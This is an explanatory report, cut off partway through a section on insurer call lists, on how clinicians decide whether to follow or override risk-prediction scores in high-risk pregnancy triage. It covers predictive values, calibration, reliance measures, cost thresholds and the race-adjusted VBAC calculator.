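# Following or overriding risk models in high-risk pregnancy triage

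## Pregnancy triage, risk scores and the clinician's choice

High-risk pregnancy triage means sorting pregnant women by how soon, where and how intensively they need care. Midwives, nurses, sonographers and obstetricians do this with checklists, measurements and their own judgement. Some now also see a risk score, which is a model's estimate of the probability of a specific complication, or a category such as "high" derived from that estimate. Clinicians can follow or override the score, and the benefit to women and babies depends on how well they choose between the two.

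A pregnancy counts as high-risk when the woman or the baby has a raised chance of serious harm, but there is no agreed threshold. *Defining high-risk pregnancy* (2025), a review protocol, notes that definitions vary between guidelines, organisations and regions. It sorts the risk factors into demographic factors, complications in earlier pregnancies, existing illness, conditions that arise during the pregnancy, and social or environmental circumstances. *Antenatal care quality and detection of risk among pregnant women* (2024), an observational study in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and South Africa, classed a woman as high-risk if she was under 20 or over 35, had a body mass index of 30 or more, or had anaemia, hypertension, diabetes, a history of systemic illness, a multiple pregnancy, a previous caesarean, or an earlier stillbirth, premature birth or similar complication.

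A healthy 36-year-old with a body mass index of 31 meets that definition on two counts, and so does a woman who is carrying twins and has a blood pressure of 150/95. Lists this broad classify many pregnancies as high-risk. *Temporal trend and influencing factors of high-risk pregnancy in China* (2026) cites estimates of 10–20% of pregnancies worldwide, 20–30% in India and 26.4% in Ethiopia. A service that cannot give extra care to a quarter of its patients has to rank them, and researchers build risk scores to do this.

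### The decisions and who makes them

Pregnancy triage consists mostly of four decisions. A care-management nurse, employed by a clinic or a health insurer, decides whom to enrol in extra care. She works down a list of pregnant patients and telephones those who seem most likely to need help. A sonographer decides whom to scan again or send to a specialist when a baby measures small or an ultrasound image is unclear, and midwives make similar referrals when, for example, a woman's blood pressure rises between visits. Midwives and obstetricians decide together whether a woman who arrives unwell should stay in hospital, go home or move to a unit with intensive care for newborns. The obstetrician decides whose delivery is urgent, often after a midwife has noticed something worrying on the cardiotocograph (CTG), the continuous recording of the fetal heart rate and the mother's contractions.

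Health systems divide these tasks differently. In Chile, community midwives start the risk assessment at the first antenatal contact, using set criteria, but clinicians decide whether to refer to a high-risk clinic (Li, Tan and colleagues, *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes*, 2026). The tasks also differ in urgency and stakes. The nurse can take days over her list, and a needless telephone call wastes a few minutes, whereas an obstetrician looking at a deteriorating heart trace may have minutes to decide on major surgery.

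More triage decisions may soon start from a risk score. Traditional antenatal care concentrates visits in late pregnancy, when most complications occur. In *The inverted pyramid of care in modern-day obstetrics*, Magee, von Dadelszen and Nicolaides (2026) argue for structured risk assessment early in pregnancy, a second screening later for some women, and surveillance matched to the results.

### One score, from the record to the bedside

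Pre-eclampsia, a disorder that combines high blood pressure with damage to other organs, affects 2–8% of pregnancies and can come on fast. *Machine Learning for Dynamic and Short-Term Prediction of Preeclampsia* (Li, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model that estimates a woman's chance of developing it within the next one, two or four weeks. The researchers used the records of 58,839 pregnancies at three NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. They trained the model at Weill Cornell and tested it on patients from Lower Manhattan Hospital and Brooklyn Methodist Hospital.

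Suppose a woman who is 36 weeks pregnant attends the Brooklyn hospital. Her record includes her age, her previous births, her weight before pregnancy and whether she is carrying more than one baby. It also includes blood pressure readings, which the software summarises as a median and a spread, and blood test results, of which it keeps only the latest. The model uses these to estimate the probability of pre-eclampsia in the next two weeks. It was built with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Strictly, the model predicts a recorded diagnosis code for pre-eclampsia, dated to the hospital admission at which the code first appeared.

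Somebody has to pick a threshold, the level of predicted risk at which an alert fires, before a probability can lead to a recommendation. The researchers reported figures for a threshold low enough to flag 90% of the women who were later diagnosed. The study was retrospective and no clinician saw a score, so it did not test the steps that follow. In a working system, the software would next have to display the result, perhaps as a percentage, a coloured band or a pop-up message. The midwife or obstetrician would weigh that against what she already knew about the woman, decide what to do, and then act by repeating the blood pressure reading, ordering tests, bringing the next visit forward, admitting the woman or delivering the baby.

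The obstetrician already knows much of what goes into the score. Blood pressure was the dominant predictor at every stage. At 32 weeks, with a two-week horizon, a version of the model using only blood pressure had an AUC (a measure of ranking explained below) of 0.780 in Brooklyn, against 0.806 for the full model. The gap was wider at Weill Cornell, at 0.797 against 0.863. An obstetrician who has just read the blood pressure chart therefore has much of the Brooklyn model's information before she sees the score. She may also have information the model lacks, such as that the patient's headache began this morning.

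### What the accuracy figures mean

The published results for Brooklyn at 36 weeks, with a two-week horizon, translate into the following picture of 1,000 women. The counts are rounded.

| | Pre-eclampsia within two weeks | No pre-eclampsia within two weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 530 | 555 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 442 | 445 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with the outcome whom the model flags, 25 of 28, or about 90%. Specificity is the share of women without the outcome whom it does not flag, 442 of 972, or 45.5%. Both depend on the eventual outcome, which the clinician cannot know when she sees the flag. She needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who go on to have the outcome. In Brooklyn that is 25 of 555, which Li, Li and colleagues give as 4.6% before rounding. The alert would fire for more than half of all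 patients, about 22 women for every one it correctly flags.

An unflagged woman's risk of developing pre-eclampsia over the fortnight is about 0.7%, against 2.8% for the whole group. This comparison is more useful than saying that 99.3% of unflagged women stay free of pre-eclampsia, which sounds more impressive than it is because 97.2% of all the women do too.

The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen woman with the outcome above a randomly chosen woman without it. AUC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. At 34 weeks, the Weill Cornell model scored 0.834 in Lower Manhattan and 0.808 in Brooklyn, which most people in the field would call good. At 36 weeks, its positive predictive value in the same hospitals was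 5.7% in Lower Manhattan and 4.6% in Brooklyn.

These figures do not conflict, because the AUC takes no account of how common the outcome is and the positive predictive value depends on it heavily:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

In Brooklyn, women who stay well outnumber those who become ill by about 35 to one, so even a model that correctly ranks most pairs of ill and well women puts far more well women than ill ones above a low threshold. Lower Manhattan shows the effect of this ratio almost in isolation, because the AUC there barely changed between 32 and 36 weeks, from 0.833 to 0.841. The share of women who would develop pre-eclampsia in the next fortnight rose from 0.5% to 3.25%, and the positive predictive value rose from 0.7% to 5.7%.

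Li, Li and colleagues describe their positive predictive values as two to four times the prevalence across pregnancy. At the two outside hospitals at 36 weeks, the ratio is a little lower, about 1.8 and 1.6. That might still justify a repeat blood pressure reading, but it would be a poor reason to induce labour. The threshold for acting depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless intervention.

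Positive predictive value, the number that matters most at the bedside, is often missing from this literature. Barada and Selvanambi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for early prediction of gestational diabetes mellitus and preeclampsia*, tabulate 47 prediction studies. Their table gives an AUC for most of the studies, marks sensitivity as not reported for more than half, and has no column for positive predictive value.

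A weaker model can have a higher positive predictive value if the outcome is more common. Li, Tan and colleagues trained separate models for Sweden, Chile and Singapore on more than 700,000 pregnancies in total, using only information available by 14 weeks. The outcome was a broad composite that included birth before 37 weeks, low birth weight, stillbirth and severe bleeding. The Chilean model's AUC was only 0.65. Yet at a threshold that flagged 30% of unaffected women, 34.5% of all flagged women had the outcome, because it occurred in nearly 22% of the Chilean pregnancies. In the Swedish model, changing the threshold to cut the false alarm rate from 50% to 30% lowered sensitivity from 69% to 50% and raised the positive predictive value only from 13.8% to 16.3%.

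### When 20% does not mean 20%

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 women with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a rule such as "refer above 20%" would then miss many of the women it was meant for.

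In Sweden and Singapore, predicted and observed risks agreed reasonably well. In Chile, the average prediction was acceptable, but the calibration slope was about 1.45, where 1 is ideal. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average. As a rough illustration, if the slope is on the usual log-odds scale and predicted and actual risk agree at the Chilean average of 22%, a woman with a score of 40% would face a risk of about 50%, and one with a score of 10% a risk of about 7%. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore advise using the models mainly to sort women into risk groups, and say that the Chilean model may need recalibrating before use.

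Each country had its own model, so this comparison shows that one method can produce well-calibrated scores in one place and badly calibrated scores in another. It does not show what happens when a model is used in a new population. Snell, Allotey and colleagues (2020) tested this in *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia*. They found 131 published models, of which only 67 came with a full equation, and could test 24 on 11 British cohorts with 217,415 women. Most were only modestly good at ranking women by risk, with AUCs between 0.6 and 0.7. Calibration was generally poor, and the errors were in the opposite direction from those in Chile. Slopes were mostly below 1, so high predictions were too high and low ones too low, probably because the developers had fitted their equations too closely to the original data. The error in the average predicted risk also varied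 widely between cohorts.

The Weill Cornell model also warrants some caution, and its output is probably safer to read as a ranking than as a percentage. Its developers weighted the rare cases more heavily in training, a common technique that tends to push predicted risks above the true rates unless somebody corrects them afterwards. Retraining on local data at Lower Manhattan improved the ranking, raising the 34-week AUC from 0.834 to 0.871 and the positive predictive value from 1.6% to 3.1%.

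### Agreement, deference and override

A midwife agrees with the model if she has already decided to refer a woman and then sees a high score. She defers to it if she had meant to send the woman home but refers her because of the score, or if she looks at the score before forming any view and simply acts on it. She overrides it if she sees its advice and chooses a different action.

Appropriate deference is hard to define. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of them with novices as participants, and found the measures fragmented. It starts from a definition based on correctness, in which people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. This works for deciding whether a photograph shows a melanoma, but works badly for a risk estimate. Of the 555 flagged women in Brooklyn,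 530 did not develop pre-eclampsia within the fortnight, so on a strict reading a midwife who rechecked all of them over-relied 530 times. Yet flagging a 5% risk is not bad advice just because the woman does not develop the condition.

A comparative standard suits risk scores better. A clinician relies on a model appropriately when she does so where it is better than her own judgement and not where it is worse. Over-reliance is relying on it where it is worse, which can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it against other evidence. Under-reliance is failing to rely on it where it is better.

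Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this idea a mathematical form. They count only the cases where the person and the model would recommend different things, and define the reliance level as

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final decision} = \text{model's advice} \mid \text{model's advice} \neq \text{person's own recommendation})$$

The restriction matters because an overall agreement rate can hide how often a clinician defers to the model. Imagine a midwife and a model who would independently reach the same answer for 900 women out of 1,000. Her agreement rate is 90% if she ignores the model every time they differ and 100% if she always gives way, so the whole range of deference spans ten percentage points. An agreement rate of 93%, which sounds like close cooperation, means that she gave way in 30 of the 100 disputes.

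Even the reliance level doesn't show whether the midwife follows the model in the right cases. Suppose the model is right in 60 of those 100 disputes and the midwife in the other 40. If she follows the model in exactly the 60 where it is right, she makes no mistakes. If she follows it in 60 picked at random, she will be right in 52 disputes on average, fewer than the 60 she would get right by always following it. Her reliance level is 60% whether she picks perfectly or at random. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both against the best that a fully rational person could do with the same information, since nobody can sort disputes perfectly.

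Their formula needs a human recommendation made before the advice arrives, so it can't be used when a midwife looks at the score first. Experimenters can meet this requirement by asking for an answer, showing the advice and asking again. In ordinary care, the alert log typically holds only the advice and the action.

Experiments outside obstetrics show that the rate at which people agree with an AI can be a misleading measure of how much they defer to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who could see an AI's suggestions made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 consultations where it erred (57%). The researchers also ran the AI silently behind consultations in which physicians could not see it, and there the physicians matched its errors in 19 of 47 (40%), because hard cases mislead both people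 and software. Deference might explain only the difference between the two rates, which was not statistically significant. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), a non-medical experiment, the researchers compared two ways of presenting advice. When the advice was correct, agreement was higher with one of them, but the order reversed once the researchers counted the cases where participants' first answers already matched the AI's.

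A low rate of deference needs to be interpreted with the same care. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) followed dermatologists who answered, saw AI advice and could then change their answers. They mostly kept their first answers, and their accuracy hardly improved. They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, which on its own would suggest vigilance, but they accepted the correction in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

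In obstetrics, recorded outcomes can make clinicians' judgement look worse than it is. Li, Tan and colleagues found that existing practice predicted complications poorly and their models did better. The AUC was 0.53 for Swedish guideline criteria against 0.65 for the model, 0.52 for midwife-led assessment in Chile against 0.65, and 0.56 for professionals' referrals in Singapore against 0.60. This is weaker evidence for deferring to the model almost everywhere than it first appears. The Swedish guideline figure came from applying the criteria to old records, and referrals in the other two countries may reflect how many clinic places existed as well as what clinicians thought. A midwife who correctly refers a woman may also prevent the complication, and the records then count her referral as a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge this problem and have begun a randomised trial comparing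 pregnancy outcomes under AI-assisted risk assessment and standard care.

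## When following or overriding a score should help

A midwife with a risk score can make two kinds of mistake. She can admit a woman who would have stayed well, or send home a woman who then becomes ill. The level of risk at which she should admit a woman and the value of overriding the score both depend on how bad each mistake is.

### The expected-cost rule

Let $p$ be the woman's probability of having the outcome. The cost of a needless action, $C_{fp}$, includes the hospital bed, the disruption and any unnecessary treatment that follows. The cost of a missed case, $C_{fn}$, is the extra harm that a woman with the condition and her baby suffer because nobody acted in time. Acting is a mistake only if the woman would have stayed well, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$. Doing nothing is a mistake only if she becomes ill, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{fn}$. Acting is cheaper when

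$$p\,C_{fn} > (1-p)\,C_{fp}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp} + C_{fn}}$$

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless admission, the admission threshold is a risk of 1/20, or 5%. A service that admits women at 5% risk accepts up to 19 needless admissions for each case it catches. Data alone can't determine that ratio, because someone has to judge how bad a seizure or a stillbirth is compared with days in hospital.

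The same arithmetic applies to a batch of overrides. Suppose a clinician dismisses $n$ flagged women, of whom $k$ turn out to be cases. The dismissals avoid a loss of $(n-k)\,C_{fp}$ from needless admissions and add a loss of $k\,C_{fn}$ from missed cases, so they help only if the event rate among the dismissed women, $k/n$, is below the threshold. Admitting women whom the model did not flag helps only if their event rate is above the threshold.

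In a hypothetical group of 100 flagged women, 20 are cases, and a clinician dismisses 40 of the 100. Each needless admission counts as one unit of harm.

| Cases among the 40 dismissed | Event rate | Needless admissions avoided | Cost of missed cases | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 39 | 19 | +20 |
| 2 | 5% | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| 6 | 15% | 34 | 114 | −80 |
| 8 | 20% | 32 | 152 | −120 |

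The last row shows the expected result if the clinician dismissed 40 women at random. If six of the 40 she dismisses are cases, she has shown some skill, since that is 15% of the women she dismissed, against 23% of the 60 she kept. She still loses 80 units, so sending a woman home can be a mistake even when the clinician is right that she is at lower risk than the other flagged women.

The same calculation applies in reverse when a midwife admits women the score did not flag. If she admits 20 and two are cases, she gains 38 units and loses 18. If none is a case, she loses 20.

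Each action has its own risk threshold, so the same score can justify a minor action but not a burdensome one. In the Brooklyn example from the previous section, 25 of 555 flagged women developed pre-eclampsia within two weeks. Suppose failing to admit a woman who develops it does 19 times as much harm as a needless admission. If each needless admission counts as one unit of harm, admitting all 555 would prevent 475 units and cause 530. Repeating a blood pressure reading is much less burdensome. If failing to take a reading that would have caught the illness does 200 times as much harm as a needless reading, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and even the unflagged women, at 0.7%, would qualify.

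The harm from a triage error also varies from woman to woman. A missed case is more dangerous for a woman who lives three hours from the hospital than for one who lives next door. A midwife who treats them differently at the same predicted risk is overriding the recommendation without disputing the score.

### Why risk alone is not enough

The rule hides an assumption about treatment, because a missed case is costly only to the extent that acting would have helped. Let $L$ be the harm that the illness does if nobody treats it, $e$ the fraction of that harm that treatment prevents, and $h$ the harm that treatment does to everyone who receives it. Then $C_{fp} = h$ and $C_{fn} = eL - h$, and the threshold becomes

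$$p > \frac{h}{eL}$$

With $h = 1$ and $L = 20$, the threshold is still 5% if treatment prevents all the harm from the illness. It rises to 10% if treatment prevents half of that harm, and to 20% if it prevents a quarter. A woman with an 8% risk should therefore have the fully effective treatment but not the half-effective one, although her score is the same in both cases. If treatment prevents only 5% of the harm from the illness, its benefit merely equals its own harm, even for a woman certain to become ill.

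A prediction study usually estimates $p$ and leaves $e$ unknown. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) make the same point about obstetric models in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions. They note that a high AUC does not establish that a threshold improves outcomes or that the intervention it triggers helps. Treatment can also be more effective for some women than for others, and the women at highest risk are not necessarily those it helps most.

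### Adherence or discretion

The argument that clinicians should follow a score once a threshold is set goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' judgements with simple formulas. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the experts. A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, whereas a midwife may weigh the same record differently on a quiet morning and at the end of a night shift, which adds error without adding information.

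More recent experiments suggest that clinicians often underuse good advice. A conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The model had a higher AUC than 78% of them, yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Neither experiment involved a pregnancy risk score.

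The best reply to the case for adherence is that comparing clinicians with models on a fixed set of facts tests only how well each combines those facts, while a clinician at the bedside can find new ones. In the classic exception, which Meehl himself supplied, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the formula, however good its record.

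Broken-leg cases also occur in obstetrics. A score might be high because somebody measured the woman's blood pressure with a cuff that was too small, and a repeat reading with the right cuff is normal. A new symptom, like the morning headache in the previous section, might have begun after the software calculated a low score. In both cases the clinician can name the fact, check it and confirm that the model did not have it.

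To bring a flagged woman's risk from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) down to the 5% threshold (odds of 1 to 19), such a fact must be at least 4.75 times as common among women who stay well as among women with the same score who become ill. To raise a woman's risk from 1% to the threshold, it must be about five times as common among those who become ill as among those who stay well. A normal reading that shows an earlier one was wrong could easily be that informative, but a general impression that a woman looks well probably isn't.

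The best argument against discretion is that clinicians see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. A midwife who dismisses a flag because the woman is young and slim is using her age and weight a second time if the model has already counted them. In a 2023 study that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites, radiologists made a related mistake when they treated the model's signal as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Defenders of discretion can answer that a service should train clinicians to recognise genuine exceptions rather than forbid all exceptions. The argument then depends on whether clinicians can choose exceptions well enough in practice, and the worked example shows that the standard is demanding.

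### What experiments show about people combined with AI

Researchers outside obstetrics have often tested whether people improve on an AI's answers. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 effect sizes. Each effect size was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

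| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI advice usually helped people, but where the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, combining the two was usually less accurate than using the AI alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%,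 and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

Triage is a decision task, and on decision tasks people and models together did worse than the baseline, the better of the two alone, by 0.27. This supports following the model if it is better than the clinician, but the comparison of midwives and models in Chile could not settle whether it is. The experiments varied greatly, with participants ranging from doctors to students and online workers, so the average is a weak guide to any one clinic. The baseline also has a slight advantage, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be partly luck.

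Many of the experiments also judged performance by overall accuracy, which counts a needless admission and a missed case as equal errors. The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) acknowledges that it may be worth keeping people involved where the AI is more accurate on average, provided that they catch rare and very serious errors. It also reports signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the +0.64 may be too high. It found no such signs in the comparison with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

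In September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues published the main challenge to the pessimistic reading, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants received that feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers.

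Feedback seemed to matter most where the AI also explained what led to its answer. There, the human-AI combination beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 with feedback and fell short by 0.31 without it. The 0.30 estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and has a 95% credible interval of −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues add that late or noisy feedback can obstruct learning, and a triage midwife may not hear how a pregnancy ended until weeks after the assessment, if at all.

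The original team has since used AI agents to find and screen studies and extract their data for a second meta-analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself. Giving people and AI different parts of the task was associated with better results, and this approach is discussed in a later section.

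This update adds little about risk scores specifically. It excluded simple predictive models, which include most risk scores, and the researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. It does weaken the idea that the 2024 result was specific to older AI.

### Where obstetric models err predictably

A clinician is more likely to override a model in the right cases if she knows where it tends to fail. Bashir, Salad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes*, list eight sources of bias in obstetric models, including unrepresentative training data, faulty measurement and outdated records. They also found little testing of these models outside the populations that supplied the data.

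Some errors come from facts that the record lacks or the software discards. The NewYork-Presbyterian model described in the previous section summarises a woman's blood pressure readings as a median and a spread. If she has had eight normal readings and a very high one this morning, the median hardly moves. The spread widens, but it would also widen if the high reading had come first and her pressure had since settled. A midwife who looks at the chart can tell the two cases apart and has good reason to act on the difference.

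Predicted risks can diverge from true risks when obesity and chronic hypertension become more common, when guidelines change the definition of a disease, or when a hospital installs a model built elsewhere. If every prediction is twice as high as it should be, a midwife who wants to act at a true risk of 5% should act when the screen shows 10%. She could make that correction herself, but other midwives would correct by different amounts. It is better for the service to measure the error and recalibrate the model once for everyone.

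The hardest error to notice comes from past treatment. For example, 1,000 women who had severe pre-eclampsia in an earlier pregnancy might have a 20% risk of having it again. Their doctors give them aspirin and watch them closely, which halves the risk, so the records show 100 cases, or 10%. A model trained on these records without data on the treatment will rank these women as safer than a group with a 12% risk that receives no special care.

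That ranking correctly forecasts what happens under current care, but using it to decide who can do without that care is dangerous. If a midwife stops the aspirin because the score is only 10%, the woman's risk returns to 20%. Calibration tests wouldn't detect the problem, because predicted and observed rates agree for as long as the treatment continues. Before using a low score to withdraw care, a clinician needs to know whether that care is why the score is low.

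Models can also be wrong for particular groups while performing well overall. One cause may be inaccurate measurements. Bashir and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in Black patients. Another cause may be how the model uses group membership itself, as an American birth calculator did until 2021.

### Race and the birth calculator

The calculator estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean will give birth vaginally if she attempts labour. The higher the score, the stronger the case for attempting labour instead of having another caesarean. The Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, a US research group, created it in 2007 and included race and ethnicity among the inputs. Black and Hispanic women received probabilities 5 to 15 percentage points lower, on average, than White women with the same clinical history.

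In *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) studied the use of the vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) calculator at four sites in 2019 and 2020. They interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients and recorded 14 antenatal visits. One site's policy was to offer labour only to women who scored above 63%. A White woman who scored 70% would qualify, but a Black woman with the same history would on average score between 55% and 65%, and could be steered to surgery. One patient with a Hispanic mother and a White father scored either 40% or 56%, depending on which ethnicity her obstetrician selected.

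Clinicians who enforced cutoffs had a safety argument, because earlier research by the Network had found that women with scores below 60% who attempted labour had complications at twice the rate of similar women who scheduled a caesarean. But that argument holds only if a given score means the same thing for every patient. Some clinicians came to doubt that it did and entered every patient as White. This systematic override made the same correction for every patient in the affected groups.

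The Network then rebuilt the calculator without race. Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean in Term Gestations*, used the records of 11,687 women who had attempted labour, 74% of whom gave birth vaginally. The new model uses age, height, weight, the reason for the earlier caesarean, previous births and chronic hypertension. Its AUC was 0.75, the same as before, so including race had not measurably improved the overall ranking.

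*Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (Syed, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 457 women at one hospital. The AUCs were 0.74 and 0.75, and the new version's predictions agreed better with the observed birth rates. That is reassuring about the hospital's patients as a whole, but only about 37 of the women were Black, too few to show whether the new calculator is well calibrated for Black women.

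The question matters because success rates differ between groups. Adjei, McMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, studied 910 women at one urban centre and found that 61% of Black women who attempted labour gave birth vaginally, compared with 81% of Asian women. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, report national rates of 67% for Black women, 71% for Asian women, 75% for Hispanic women and 77% for White women. Asian women had the highest rate in the first study but a lower rate than White women in the second, which is a reason not to treat such differences as fixed facts about a group.

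A model without race could therefore be too optimistic for some women, but adding race back would not make it a better guide to what a woman can achieve. An attempted labour often ends in caesarean because an obstetrician decides that it has gone on too long. If obstetricians decide this sooner for Black women, the lower chance of vaginal birth predicted by a model that includes race reflects how these women are treated rather than their own ability to give birth vaginally.

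The harm from each kind of error may also vary by group. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* compares serious complications among women with an earlier caesarean. Among Black and Latina women, planned caesareans had higher rates of these complications than vaginal births did, while among White women the rates were similar. This suggests that the old calculator may have pushed women towards surgery in the groups for which surgery was worse. However, the comparison makes choosing labour look safer than it is, because it leaves out attempts that end in an unplanned caesarean, which are the most dangerous.

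Hikade and colleagues found no shift in national birth records after the change to the calculator, either in how many women attempted labour or in how many gave birth vaginally. The rate ratios, overall and for the four largest racial and ethnic groups, were between 0.99 and 1.04. Perhaps few hospitals had applied strict cutoffs, or many clinicians had stopped trusting the race adjustment before 2021. National averages could also hide real changes at hospitals like the one with the 63% rule.

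### The missing counterfactual

In the study by Rubashkin and colleagues, a Black woman they call Destiny had a score of 12%. Her obstetrician discussed the options with her at length and supported her wish to attempt labour, despite the doubts of a colleague on call. She gave birth vaginally.

Destiny's successful labour doesn't show that the calculator was wrong and the obstetrician right. If 12% was accurate, about one woman in eight with that score would succeed, and Destiny may have been one of them. Nobody knows how she would have recovered from a planned caesarean. The decision may well have been right because she valued a vaginal birth so highly, and that would have been equally true if the labour had failed.

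When a clinician overrides a risk score, the record shows what happened to the woman but not what would have happened if the clinician had followed the advice. For a woman flagged for admission, it can show her outcome after being admitted or after being sent home, but not both.

| Clinician's choice | What happened | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sent her home | She became ill | Admission might have prevented it, or made no difference |
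| Sent her home | She stayed well | Probably the same, perhaps with harm from needless treatment |
| Admitted her | She stayed well | She might have become ill at home, or never been in danger |
| Admitted her | She became ill | She might have fared worse at home, or the same |

Adding up outcomes across many women does not solve this problem, because clinicians choose whom to dismiss. The clinician described earlier dismissed 40 women, six of whom became ill. An auditor would find illness in 15% of the women she sent home and 23% of those she admitted, and might conclude that her override helped, although it lost 80 units. If admission prevented half of the illness among the women admitted, only seven of those 60 women, or 12%, would become ill. The women she sent home would then have the higher rate of illness, even though she had dismissed the same women.

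A better audit would follow up the dismissed women and compare their event rate with the threshold. That would show whether the women she dismissed were at low enough risk, provided nobody treated them elsewhere. It still wouldn't show how much admission would have helped them, and the threshold depends on that.

The same gap affects the data models learn from. Grobman and colleagues could only use data from women who had attempted labour, since nobody can observe whether a woman who had a planned caesarean would have given birth vaginally. A hospital that enforces a cutoff of 63% produces almost no records of women below it attempting labour, so it has almost no data that could show the cutoff is too high. Random assignment avoids this problem. If chance decides which clinicians see a score, or which women receive the recommended care, the groups should be alike in everything else, and the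 difference in their outcomes is an estimate of the effect of seeing the score or receiving the care.

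## Nurses choosing which pregnant women to contact

A nurse can tolerate many false alarms on her call list, but she cannot help a woman who isn't on it. Both points are relevant to *Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care* (2023), the most detailed study of nurses using a pregnancy risk score. Mozannar, Utsumi and colleagues built two models with care-management nurses at Independence Blue Cross, a Philadelphia health insurer that also funded the research.

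The insurer's software already picked out women for the nurses to review. In interviews, the nurses said that many of these women were no longer pregnant or were at low risk, and that they could not see why the software had chosen them.

### From insurance claims to a call list

An insurer has to use the bills that clinics, laboratories and pharmacies send to infer that a member is pregnant. Every week, the first model checks for billing codes that clearly mark the start or end of a pregnancy. If it finds none, a logistic regression uses other recent bills to estimate the probability of pregnancy. The software smooths this estimate over five weeks and counts the woman as pregnant once the estimate passes a threshold and has risen twice in a row.

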